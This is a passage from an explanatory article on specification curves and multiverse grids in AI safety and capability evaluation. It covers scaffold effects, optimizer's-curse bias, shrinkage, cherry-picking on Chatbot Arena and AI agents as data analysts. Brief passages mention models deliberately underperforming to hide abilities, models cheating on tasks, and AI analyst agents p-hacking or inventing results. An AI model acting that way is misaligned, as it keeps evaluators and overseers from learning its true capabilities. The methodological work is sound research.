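| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change from direct call to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
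| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Switching from direct calls to map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8 on the same questions, a difference of 35.6 points. The average change was 0.4 points. Opus fell from first place to third, so anyone who chose a model by its direct-call score and then deployed it with map-reduce would have chosen the wrong one.

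This is an interaction between model and scaffold, so a scaffold that raises one model's score may lower another's. Evaluators therefore can't limit a new model's grid to the configurations that were strong on last year's model.

#### The scoring rule

Gringras scored the multiple-choice benchmarks by extracting the chosen letter. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each answer was a refusal. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras looked for typical refusal phrases instead. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

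Gringras then checked five exploratory findings under both rules. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. DeepSeek fell 14.2 points on one measure under the keyword rule but rose 3.6 points under the judge model. The share of partial answers inside scaffolds that appeared to leak harmful information was 39.3 percent under the keyword rule and 4.4 percent under the judge. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced needless refusals changed little (15.3 points against 13.7). Both rules scored the same saved answers, so the differences come entirely from an analysis choice.

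#### Variance and reliability

Benchmark choice explained 15.1 percent of the variance in the answers, scaffold choice 0.5 percent, and the interaction between the two 1.5 percent. The interaction explained more than the scaffold alone because map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by about 19 points but raised them on XSTest by about 8.

The 0.5 percent is not directly comparable with the 63 percent for scaffolds in the invented grid, because they are shares of different variances. The invented grid compares 36 scores, each already averaged over 200 tasks. Gringras compares individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, and 77.6 percent of the variance is between answers within the same cell. If the invented grid were analyzed by individual task results, scaffolds would explain less than 2 percent of the variance, even though they change the score by 16 points. Gringras also warns against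 reading the small share as a sign that scaffolds are harmless, because DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

To find out whether one overall safety score would be useful, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient. It estimates how far the differences between models' average scores would persist if someone picked other scaffolds and benchmarks. With four of each, the standard formula is:

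G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/4 + σ²(mb)/4 + σ²(rest)/16]

σ²(m) is the variance due to stable differences between models, σ²(ms) and σ²(mb) are the variances from the model–scaffold and model–benchmark interactions, and σ²(rest) is the remaining variance. A value near 1 means the ranking would stay about the same with other tests, and a value near 0 means it depends on which tests the evaluator chose.

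The estimated coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models, after Gringras dropped Gemini for its missing sycophancy scores. The result gives no support for basing a release decision on an overall score, though it doesn't prove that such a score is useless. Using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimate to about 0.51. The coefficient concerns only the ranking of models, so it doesn't measure how accurately an evaluator could place a single model above or below a threshold.

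The estimate changed between versions of the study. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early 2026 post about the study, reported a coefficient of 0.000 and concluded that no overall score had any reliability. The current paper, dated October 1, still reports 0.00 on the data before exclusions, so data cleaning accounts for much of the change. The multiple-choice score on BBQ also rose between versions, from 83.0 to 94.3 percent, which is a larger change than the average effect of any scaffold in the study.

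#### What the curves could not detect

The study measures bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, which are safety behaviours that a developer wants to be good in every setting. A capability evaluation instead looks for the setting in which the model does best, so the effect sizes may not carry over to capability scores. The one capability comparison used five models and 50 questions from MMLU, the academic knowledge test. The models scored 85.4 percent with multiple-choice options and 76.2 percent without, but the two formats were also scored differently.

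The two curves also leave out much of the study's grid. Gringras ran six models in four configurations on four benchmarks, but the primary curve varies only analysis choices, namely which of these results to pool and how to treat unreadable answers. A curve like the one in the invented example would instead have one dot for each way of running a given model.

Map-reduce looked harmful in all 18 specifications, but part of the cause was how the scaffold handled the questions. When it split up a multiple-choice question, the copies of the model that answered the parts almost never saw the answer options. Restoring the options on 200 questions recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama. Every specification used the same runs, so no reanalysis of the original answers could have revealed this problem. This limits what agreement across the specifications can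 prove.

The curve also did not reveal a software bug. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring code looked for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the word "I" at the start of a sentence. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, and fixing it shrank the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. An evaluator with a 36-cell grid still has to read transcripts from several cells, since a shared bug can move the whole curve without changing its shape.

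Gringras worked alone and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, a conflict of interest that the paper discusses at length. Without Opus in the data, the average map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but stays significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The three scaffolds are simple versions that lack the tools and memory of commercial products.

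### Curves for simulated people

Other early specification curves for AI models come from social science, where researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents or study them like participants in psychology experiments. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varies the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt's style and the amount of demographic detail in it. Most of these are choices about how to run the model, so the design is closer to an elicitation grid than Gringras's curves are.

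In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh apply what they call Prompt Specification Curve Analysis to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The paper is listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their multiverse has 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications. The choices are the model, the persona it plays, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of solved examples.

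The simulated respondents showed the expected difference between the two parties in 95, 95 and 83 percent of cases on the three questions. Shuffled data gave about 49 percent, the share expected by chance. This comparison is a version of the joint test, and it works because "the party label makes no difference" is a sensible null hypothesis. The size of the difference was less reliable. On the well-posed questions, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real voters.

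The choice that explained the most variance differed between questions. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16 percent of the variance and the choice of model 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most. Capability scores will probably vary in a similar way, because the dimension that explains the most variance on hacking tasks may explain little on biology questions. One pilot study therefore can't show which dimensions every later grid should include.

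Vaccaro built a specification curve for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The grid crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

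Vaccaro presents the curve as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor. The spread is also wider than a single model's curve would be, because it mixes nine models and five questions that may really differ. The outlier rule is an analysis choice, so the 2,430 results come from only 1,215 sets of runs.

### Grids for dangerous capabilities

None of these curves measures a dangerous capability. UK AISI varied the token budget in fine steps on hacking challenges, but no other setting. McFadyen and colleagues tested combinations of token budget and feedback, but with a single scaffold. According to Gringras, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already include scaffolds in their tests for dangerous capabilities. Using scaffolds is a step towards stronger elicitation, but a developer can test with several and publish only one score.

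Gringras left weapons knowledge and hacking out of the study because such tests could reveal new methods of attack. Developers can give the same reason for keeping a grid private. If a published curve showed that one scaffold doubled a model's score on a weapons-related test, a malicious user would know where to focus.

However, a developer could publish the scores without the recipes. In the invented example, it could release all 36 scores under labels such as "scaffold 3" and "prompt 2", and give the software and prompts to a regulator or an outside auditor. The public could see how wide the spread is and which dimensions produce it, but only the regulator or auditor could judge whether scaffold 3 was a serious attempt to elicit the model's best performance. PREP-Eval, the preregistration template, already lets evaluators keep sensitive details out of the public record.

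## Should readers look at the highest score or at the whole distribution?

In the fields where specification curves originated, a result that appears in only 3 of 36 specifications is suspect. All 36 address the same question, such as whether feminine hurricane names cause more deaths, so the 33 that show no significant effect count against the 3 that do. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about two of the 36 would be significant by chance even if there were no effect.

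A capability test measures whether a model can do something under conditions that a user could arrange. If a model writes a working exploit in 3 of 36 configurations, an attacker needs only one of those three. The other 33 show only how much skill or luck it takes to find a configuration that works. For a misuse threshold, readers should therefore look first at the top of the distribution.

One success across many configurations is good evidence of a capability only on a task that luck can't solve, such as writing an exploit that has to run, and only after the evaluator has read the transcript to rule out cheating. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a better than 99.99 percent chance (1 − 0.75³⁶) of getting it right at least once in 36 configurations.

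A single solved task is also better evidence than a single high score. A score of 50 percent on 100 tasks is an estimate that depends partly on luck, so an evaluator who takes the highest of 36 such scores is also selecting for luck.

### How luck inflates the highest score

Suppose all 36 configurations in a grid have a true score of 40 percent, and the evaluator tests each on 100 tasks with one attempt per task. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 36 will on average be about 2.1 standard errors above the true score, or about 50 percent. At least one configuration would reach a capability threshold of 50 percent in about 63 percent of such evaluations, even though every true score is 10 points below it.

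Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes managers who estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate, which then tends to be worth less than estimated. The average shortfall grows slowly with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at 0.85 standard errors for 3 equally good options and about 2 for 30.

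Real differences between the options reduce the bias, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their own simulation. With two configurations and a standard error of 4.9 points each, the winner's score is on average 2.8 points too high if the true scores are equal and 1 point too high if they are 10 points apart. If they are 20 points apart, the winner's score is almost exactly right on average, because luck hardly ever changes which one wins. The bias is worst in grids full of near-duplicates, such as dozens of paraphrases of one prompt.

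### Shared tasks make the bias smaller

The 36 configurations in a real grid all face the same tasks, so their scores are correlated. Suppose that in every configuration the model always solves 20 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Its true score is still 40 percent. Only the 40 uncertain tasks can make the configurations' scores differ, and they contribute a standard error of 3.2 points. The expected highest score therefore falls from about 50 to about 47 percent.

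In general, if ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two configurations and e is the number of standard errors for that many options (2.1 for 36), then:

bias of the highest score ≈ e × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is 0.58. If the model's success on each task were fixed, ρ would be 1, all 36 scores would be identical and the bias would disappear.

Correlation also makes the average score less certain than it looks. Treating the 3,600 runs in this example as independent gives the average score a standard error of 0.8 points. If the evaluator drew the 100 tasks at random from a larger pool, the correct figure is about 3.8 points, because a chance draw of easy tasks raises every configuration's score. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary software, recommends a hierarchical bootstrap for this reason. The evaluator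 resamples the scenarios, then the configurations within each scenario, then the repeated runs within each configuration. This method is better suited to an average over conditions the agent might meet than to the highest score an attacker could find.

### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to pick the best configuration on one set of tasks and rerun it on tasks not used to choose it. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. In the example with 36 equally good configurations, a winner that scored 50 percent would average 40 percent on 100 new tasks, and it would reach the 50 percent threshold again only about 3 percent of the time.

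*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this drop. In each round, a small open model wrote four new versions of its current instruction, and the study compared the best version's lead on the selection items with its lead on held-out items. Across nine settings with 8 to 256 selection items, the lead shrank by about as much as a simple model of sampling noise predicted.

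The evaluator must report the held-out score even if it is lower than the search score, since taking the higher of the two would bring the bias back. The held-out score is a fair estimate for the configuration that won, but that configuration may be only the second or third best and have won by luck, so on average the score slightly underestimates the best configuration in the grid. The bigger difficulty is that dangerous capability tests often have few tasks, and every task the evaluator holds out makes the search noisier.

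Repeated attempts help when there are no spare tasks. Ten attempts at each task in the mixed example would cut the answer noise from 3.2 points to 1, and the bias of the highest score from nearly 7 points to about 2. The evaluator could instead repeat only the best few configurations, but should then leave out their first scores, because averaging a winner's first score with one repeat keeps half of the bias. Repeats cannot show whether the 100 tasks were unusually easy for the model.

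An evaluator can also estimate the inflation by resampling, but the ordinary bootstrap gives a poor range for the highest score. Each resample takes a new maximum over scores that already contain luck, so the range is too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction for leaderboards that uses resamples smaller than the benchmark (the rule in its simulations gives 63 tasks for a benchmark of 100). The correction reduced the inflation of the top score but left nearly tied models hard to rank. This is rarely a problem for a safety evaluator, who seldom needs to know which of two equally good configurations came first.

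### Shrinking noisy scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was to treat each estimate with some scepticism and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. For a grid, the simplest version is:

shrunk score = grid mean + w × (observed score − grid mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of one score and τ is the true spread between configurations. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 7 points and s is 4.9, then τ² is about 49 − 24 = 25 and w is 0.51. A score of 50 percent in a grid with a mean of 40 then shrinks to 45. If the observed standard deviation were only 4.9 points, noise alone would explain it, and every score would shrink to the mean.

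HiBayES, a software package from UK AISI, does this within a full statistical model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe it as a tool for tests with nested data and few data points, sometimes fewer than 20 per evaluation. With configurations in place of the subject areas in their first example, a simplified version of their model is:

- correct answers in configuration c ~ Binomial(n_c, p_c)
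- log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = θ_c
- θ_c ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats each answer as a success or failure with probability p_c. The second converts that probability to log-odds, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. The third treats each configuration's log-odds as a draw from one common distribution, whose mean μ and spread σ the software estimates along with the scores. This produces partial pooling, in which the estimate for a configuration with few runs is pulled strongly toward the common mean, while the estimate for one with thousands of runs hardly changes. The model gives a range of plausible true scores for each configuration. An evaluator can add terms for the scaffold, the prompt and the difficulty of each task.

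Luettgau and colleagues' example also shows why a plain average over all runs can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the HiBayES model estimated its ability at 47 percent on coding and 84 percent on reasoning. Averaging all the answers gives about 78 percent, because most of them were to reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 65 percent, midway between the two areas. Averaging all the runs in a grid causes the same problem if the evaluator gives promising configurations extra runs.

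Shrinkage depends on assumptions, and a wrong one can be dangerous in a safety test. The coding example starts from the expectation that areas differ by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is 2 or 3 points near a score of 50 percent. Thousands of answers outweighed that expectation. But if an evaluator fixed σ at 0.1 for a grid with 100 tasks per configuration, one configuration's score of 58 percent in a grid averaging 40 would shrink to about 43. If that configuration had the only scaffold that suited the model, the adjustment would hide a real ability. Including a term for each dimension helps, because a configuration's score then shrinks towards the score predicted from its own scaffold and prompt.

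Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equally if the narrower of their two ranges lies entirely inside the wider one. A noisy configuration has a wide range that can contain almost any narrower one, so under this rule poor data would count as evidence of no difference. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance, as in Gringras's study, avoids this problem.

Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models do better than simpler methods when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper whose models are part of the HiBayES package, compared them with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning changed with the amount of data only a quarter as much as estimates from the bootstrap that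 also accounted for nested data. That comparison was about the effect of a setting, and a grid's highest score is harder to estimate. Shrinkage is a sensible way to choose which configurations to rerun, but a held-out score for the winner relies on fewer assumptions.

### Best prompt or average prompt

The choice of summary can change which model looks strongest. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, defined three summaries of a model's scores across paraphrases of the same instruction:

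- **Best-prompt performance (MaxP)** is the highest score over all the paraphrases.
- **Average-prompt performance (AvgP)** is the mean score over all the paraphrases.
- **The combined score** is MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)), which marks a model down if its best prompt is much better than its typical one.

On a task that asked for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best-prompt score, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores were 0.32 and 0.30. A model with a best-prompt score of 0.60 and an average of 0.50 would get a combined score of 0.54. Across the whole benchmark, models built on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as those built on Google's T5 on best prompts but tended to have lower averages, because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases.

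Chance can't explain these gaps. Each task had about 240 paraphrases, and each score came from 100 examples. If Falcon's true score were 17 percent with every paraphrase, its highest observed score would be only about 28 percent by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues still advise developers to confirm the best prompt on new examples.

They recommend best-prompt performance to developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and average-prompt performance to companies describing a new model. Someone willing to try many prompts to elicit a dangerous capability is in the same position as the product developer. A safety evaluator who reported only the average would have ranked Falcon and Vicuna weak at a task they could do three times out of four with the right wording. These are 2023 models, and stronger ones are probably less sensitive to wording, but the choice of scaffold could cause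 the same reversal.

### Reporting how much effort a score took

The highest score doesn't show how much the evaluator searched to find it. Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number tried.

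The calculation needs no extra runs. Sort the B scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_B. The chance that n random draws, with repeats allowed, all fall among the lowest i scores is (i/B)ⁿ, so:

expected best of n = Σᵢ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the best score drawn. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula gives values that are too low on average, and derived an unbiased version that draws without repeats. Both give a curve for the invented grid of 36 configurations:

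| Configurations tried at random | Expected best, with repeats | Expected best, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| 20 | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| 36 | 56.6% | 58.0% |

The curve shows how many random tries a reported score corresponds to. The fixed protocol's 34 percent is below the average for a single random try, so it reflects very little elicitation. A score of 50 percent corresponds to about five tries. An attacker who tried five different configurations at random would have a 62 percent chance of finding at least one of the six that reach the 50 percent threshold. That probability is a better guide to the risk than the number of configurations that reach the threshold.

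Dodge and colleagues used their curve to estimate effort that other researchers hadn't reported. Matching the published score of one question-answering system took 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on a graphics processor. They also found that a simple text classifier scored higher than a neural network when researchers ran fewer than 10 trials, and lower when they ran more. Of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, only 10 percent reported the number of trials and 8 percent the range of settings searched.

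Tang and colleagues showed that the downward bias could reverse a comparison between two models. They also found that, at n = 20, 95 percent bootstrap confidence intervals for the expected best score contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time. In their 2021 reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge and colleagues compared three formulas and found that the unbiased one varied more between samples. The original formula had the lowest mean squared error and, in a test on two real models, led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one, so they still recommended it. Mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but at a capability threshold an underestimate is usually more dangerous, which favours the unbiased formula.

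Neither formula removes the luck in the scores. If every configuration in a grid truly scored 40 percent, the curve would still climb towards 50 percent. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best of n configurations on half of the tasks and plotting its score on the other half. The curve also assumes random search, but skilled evaluators learn from each result, so they should reach a high score in fewer tries than the curve implies.

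### The highest score is still a lower bound

Even a confirmed highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Dodge and colleagues make no claims beyond the number of trials they ran, and a curve that flattens at its right-hand end may mean only that the evaluator has run out of options to try. For example, a large grid of prompts and effort levels built around the official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have missed the two settings that OpenAI used to nearly triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

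A model that deliberately underperforms may do so in every configuration, so a low curve can't rule out an ability that the model is hiding.

The position of the best configuration in the grid gives some evidence of whether stronger elicitation would raise the score further. In the invented example, the best configuration uses the strongest option on every dimension, so the evaluator has found no point at which more elicitation stops helping. A better scaffold would probably raise the maximum. If larger budgets did no better than a middling one, the evaluator would have some reason to think that increasing the budget further wouldn't help. If the score keeps rising with the budget, as it did on UK AISI's hacking challenges, the highest score depends on the largest budget the evaluator tried, and the evaluator should report that budget next to the score.

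## Does reporting the whole grid prevent cherry-picking?

Reporting the whole grid stops an evaluator from running many configurations and publishing only the convenient score, but the evaluator can still choose a convenient grid. The clearest recent case of developers choosing which result to publish comes from a public chatbot leaderboard.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each player's skill from paired contests. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52 percent of their contests.

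In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about 2 million Arena contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several unreleased variants of a model at once under anonymous names, see the scores and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private variants on Arena. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private tests by academic labs.

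These variants were different versions of a model, not different configurations of the same model, but publishing the best score favors lucky results in the same way.

Singh and colleagues measured how much luck affects a score by submitting the same small model twice without telling the operator. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

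Arena correctly replied that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The error bars were about 21 points either way, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer that publishes the best of many tests exploits this noise. With error bars of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. The inflation shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

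Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper, because Singh and colleagues had chosen its spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulation is the weaker part of their evidence, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. On access, Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since the start of 2025.

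Arena's other defence was that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the model that won. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

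Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) include neither change. Developers may still test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and may withdraw a variant before its test ends. Arena gives them the results privately.

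Arena's rules now limit the damage from cherry-picking. If a model's votes came from before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that shows a model on the site shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

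The new votes retest the winner, which removes the luck from its score, but readers can't learn from them how many variants lost. This matters because private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests.

A developer near a capability threshold could use the same method to publish its lowest score. A private test of weapons knowledge would have no new votes to correct that score. A rule that required developers to publish all 27 scores would immediately expose the choice.

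### Changing the evaluation instead of the model

An evaluator can also pick a convenient scoring method without changing the model. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) showed how much this can affect fairness scores, using models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. The paper measured fairness as the largest gap between racial groups in either the share of insured people the model correctly identifies or the share of uninsured people it wrongly counts as insured. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the worst possible score.

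They trained models under 61,440 combinations of design choices, then evaluated each model in 28 ways. The 28 came from three decisions: whether to compare racial groups separately or compare only the largest group with everyone else, whether to leave certain groups out of the test data, and which of seven populations to test on, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens.

For 94.51 percent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two models that Simson and colleagues examined closely scored 1.000 and 0.638 under the standard evaluation, but each scored a perfect 0 under some other evaluation. The researchers use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an evaluation because it gives a favorable score.

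Part of the spread probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 percent of the training data, and in a group that small, a few people can move an error rate from 0 to 100 percent. Simson and colleagues also tested leaving groups out, which they strongly discourage. The 28 evaluations are therefore options a dishonest developer could try, and not all of them are equally sensible.

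Publishing all 28 scores would stop the developer from showing only the perfect one. But the developer could instead publish a smaller set, call it complete, and include only flattering evaluations, such as the 14 that compare the largest racial group with everyone else. Simson and colleagues found that this grouping can consistently hide unequal treatment of minorities.

### How a developer can still manipulate a grid

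The invented grid of 36 configurations shows what each manipulation would achieve. Its highest score is 58 percent, and six configurations reach the 50 percent threshold.

A developer can pad the grid by running all 36 configurations a second time with a token budget so small that every score halves, and justify the additions as representing users who spend little. The share of configurations at or above the threshold would fall from 6 of 36 (17 percent) to 6 of 72 (8 percent), and the median from 40.5 to 27 percent. An attacker who tries five configurations at random would appear to have a 36 percent chance of finding one that reaches the threshold, down from 62 percent. The model would be the same, and its highest score would still be 58 percent. A developer that wants its model to look strong can instead add near-copies of its best configuration.

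Padding a grid with weak specifications therefore only misleads readers who look at shares, medians or averages. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hall and colleagues to treat any result that appears in even one justified specification as possible. Weak additions can't hide a high score from someone who reads a grid this way.

Leaving out strong options lowers the highest score. Without the strong scaffold, the invented grid has 24 configurations and its highest score falls to 50 percent. Removing fine-tuning as well leaves 12 configurations and a highest score of 43 percent, clearly below the threshold. A plot of either smaller grid would look as complete as a plot of the full one.

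Low effort inside a configuration is harder to detect. Suppose the developer lists the strong scaffold but sets it up carelessly, so that it cuts off part of the task instructions and performs no better than the middle one. The highest score is again 50 percent, but now the strong scaffold appears in the lower panel. The curve also levels off between the middle and strong scaffolds, which a reader could take as a sign that better elicitation wouldn't help. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an engineer with 36 configurations to set up has less time to debug each one.

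A developer can also drop runs or change how runs are scored. The best configuration in the invented grid solves 116 of the 200 tasks. If the developer counts 20 of those successes as failures because of suspected cheating, the score falls from 58 to 48 percent. Some rejections are legitimate, since models do cheat and software does crash, so a ban on excluding runs would create other errors. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, counting crashed runs as wrong halved the largest gap.

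Finally, a developer can produce several complete grids, or run the same grid on several versions of the model, and publish only one. This is the same problem as on Arena, but with whole grids instead of single scores.

### Two curves from the same data

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from complete grids without hiding anything. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve analysis of whether digital technology harms teenagers' well-being, using three large surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom with 355,358 participants. In *Beyond Cherry-Picking*, a post about the study, they warned that researchers who look through a large dataset and report what they find will produce many false positives.

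In *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter that covers the same study, Orben explains why she didn't rely on preregistration. The surveys were freely available online, so nobody could prove they hadn't already looked at the data. A developer that has had its own model for months is in a similar position.

Orben counted 372 reasonable specifications for one American survey, 40,966 for the other and 603,979,752 for the British survey, and ran 20,004 of the British ones. The median effects in the three surveys were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of technology use. She concluded that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, probably too little to justify a change in policy.

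Jean Twenge and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022. They reproduced the original results with the original specifications, then changed which specifications they included. They separated social media from television and other screen use, and girls from boys, and dropped control variables that might be part of how technology affects well-being. They also gave each questionnaire equal weight, so that one with many subscales couldn't dominate. For girls and social media, the median effects were between −0.11 and −0.24. They called this association substantial and noted that it was stronger than the link between girls' mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use.

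Twenge and colleagues could reproduce the original numbers, so they disagreed with Orben and Przybylski about which specifications to include, not about the calculations. In reply to a commentary by Twenge and colleagues, Orben and Przybylski denied that their own choices had produced the small effects.

Orben's own breakdown of the British survey shows how much the mix mattered:

| Specifications included | Median effect |
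|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Teenagers' own reports of well-being | −0.046 |
| Parents' reports of well-being | close to 0 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |

The size of the full set also had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Orben allowed any combination of the questions about well-being, and each extra question doubles the number of combinations. The parents' questionnaire had 25 questions and the teenagers' had 24, so two-thirds of the 604 million specifications used parents' answers. The sample she ran was split almost evenly between parents and teenagers. If she had run the full set, one extra question would have unintentionally padded it with parents' results and pulled the median towards them.

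A third analysis suggests that the pooled median included effects in different directions. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) used a Bayesian version of the method and found that social media use was associated with lower well-being when teenagers rated themselves, but higher well-being when their parents rated them. The negative association with teenagers' own ratings was stronger for girls. The first two teams were therefore partly estimating different quantities. All three analyses are correlational, so none shows that technology causes the difference in well-being.

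A similar dispute could arise over an AI model. A developer might report a low median over hundreds of configurations, and a critic might build a smaller grid from the strongest ones and report that the model is dangerous. Both could honestly report their whole grid. Orben herself writes that specification curve analysis is "no panacea". The dispute would be harder to sustain if both sides had first agreed on the estimand, such as the highest score a skilled individual could reach.

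### AI analysts who find what they expect

AI agents now make it cheap to produce many defensible analyses. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets with a hypothesis for each:

- soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin,
- AI assistance makes programmers slower,
- people who watch more national television news have a tighter link between their political label and their policy views.

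They specified the quantity each agent had to estimate. The agents then cleaned the data, chose the statistical model and wrote a report without human help.

Bertran and colleagues used four language models as analysts (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models), each under five prompts. The first prompt was neutral and asked for a rigorous analysis. The second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third as probably true. The fourth told the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis while staying within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The team aimed for about 30 valid runs for each combination of dataset, model and prompt. An AI auditor read every full transcript and removed runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

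The valid analyses still gave conflicting results. On the television question, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive. Runs given the p-hacking prompt supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than runs given the sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. Changing the language model also shifted the results.

The agents reached these results through ordinary analysis choices. With the programming data, agents under the p-hacking prompt removed outliers much more often. With the soccer data, they were less likely to account for repeated observations of the same player, and ignoring that repetition makes results look more certain than they are.

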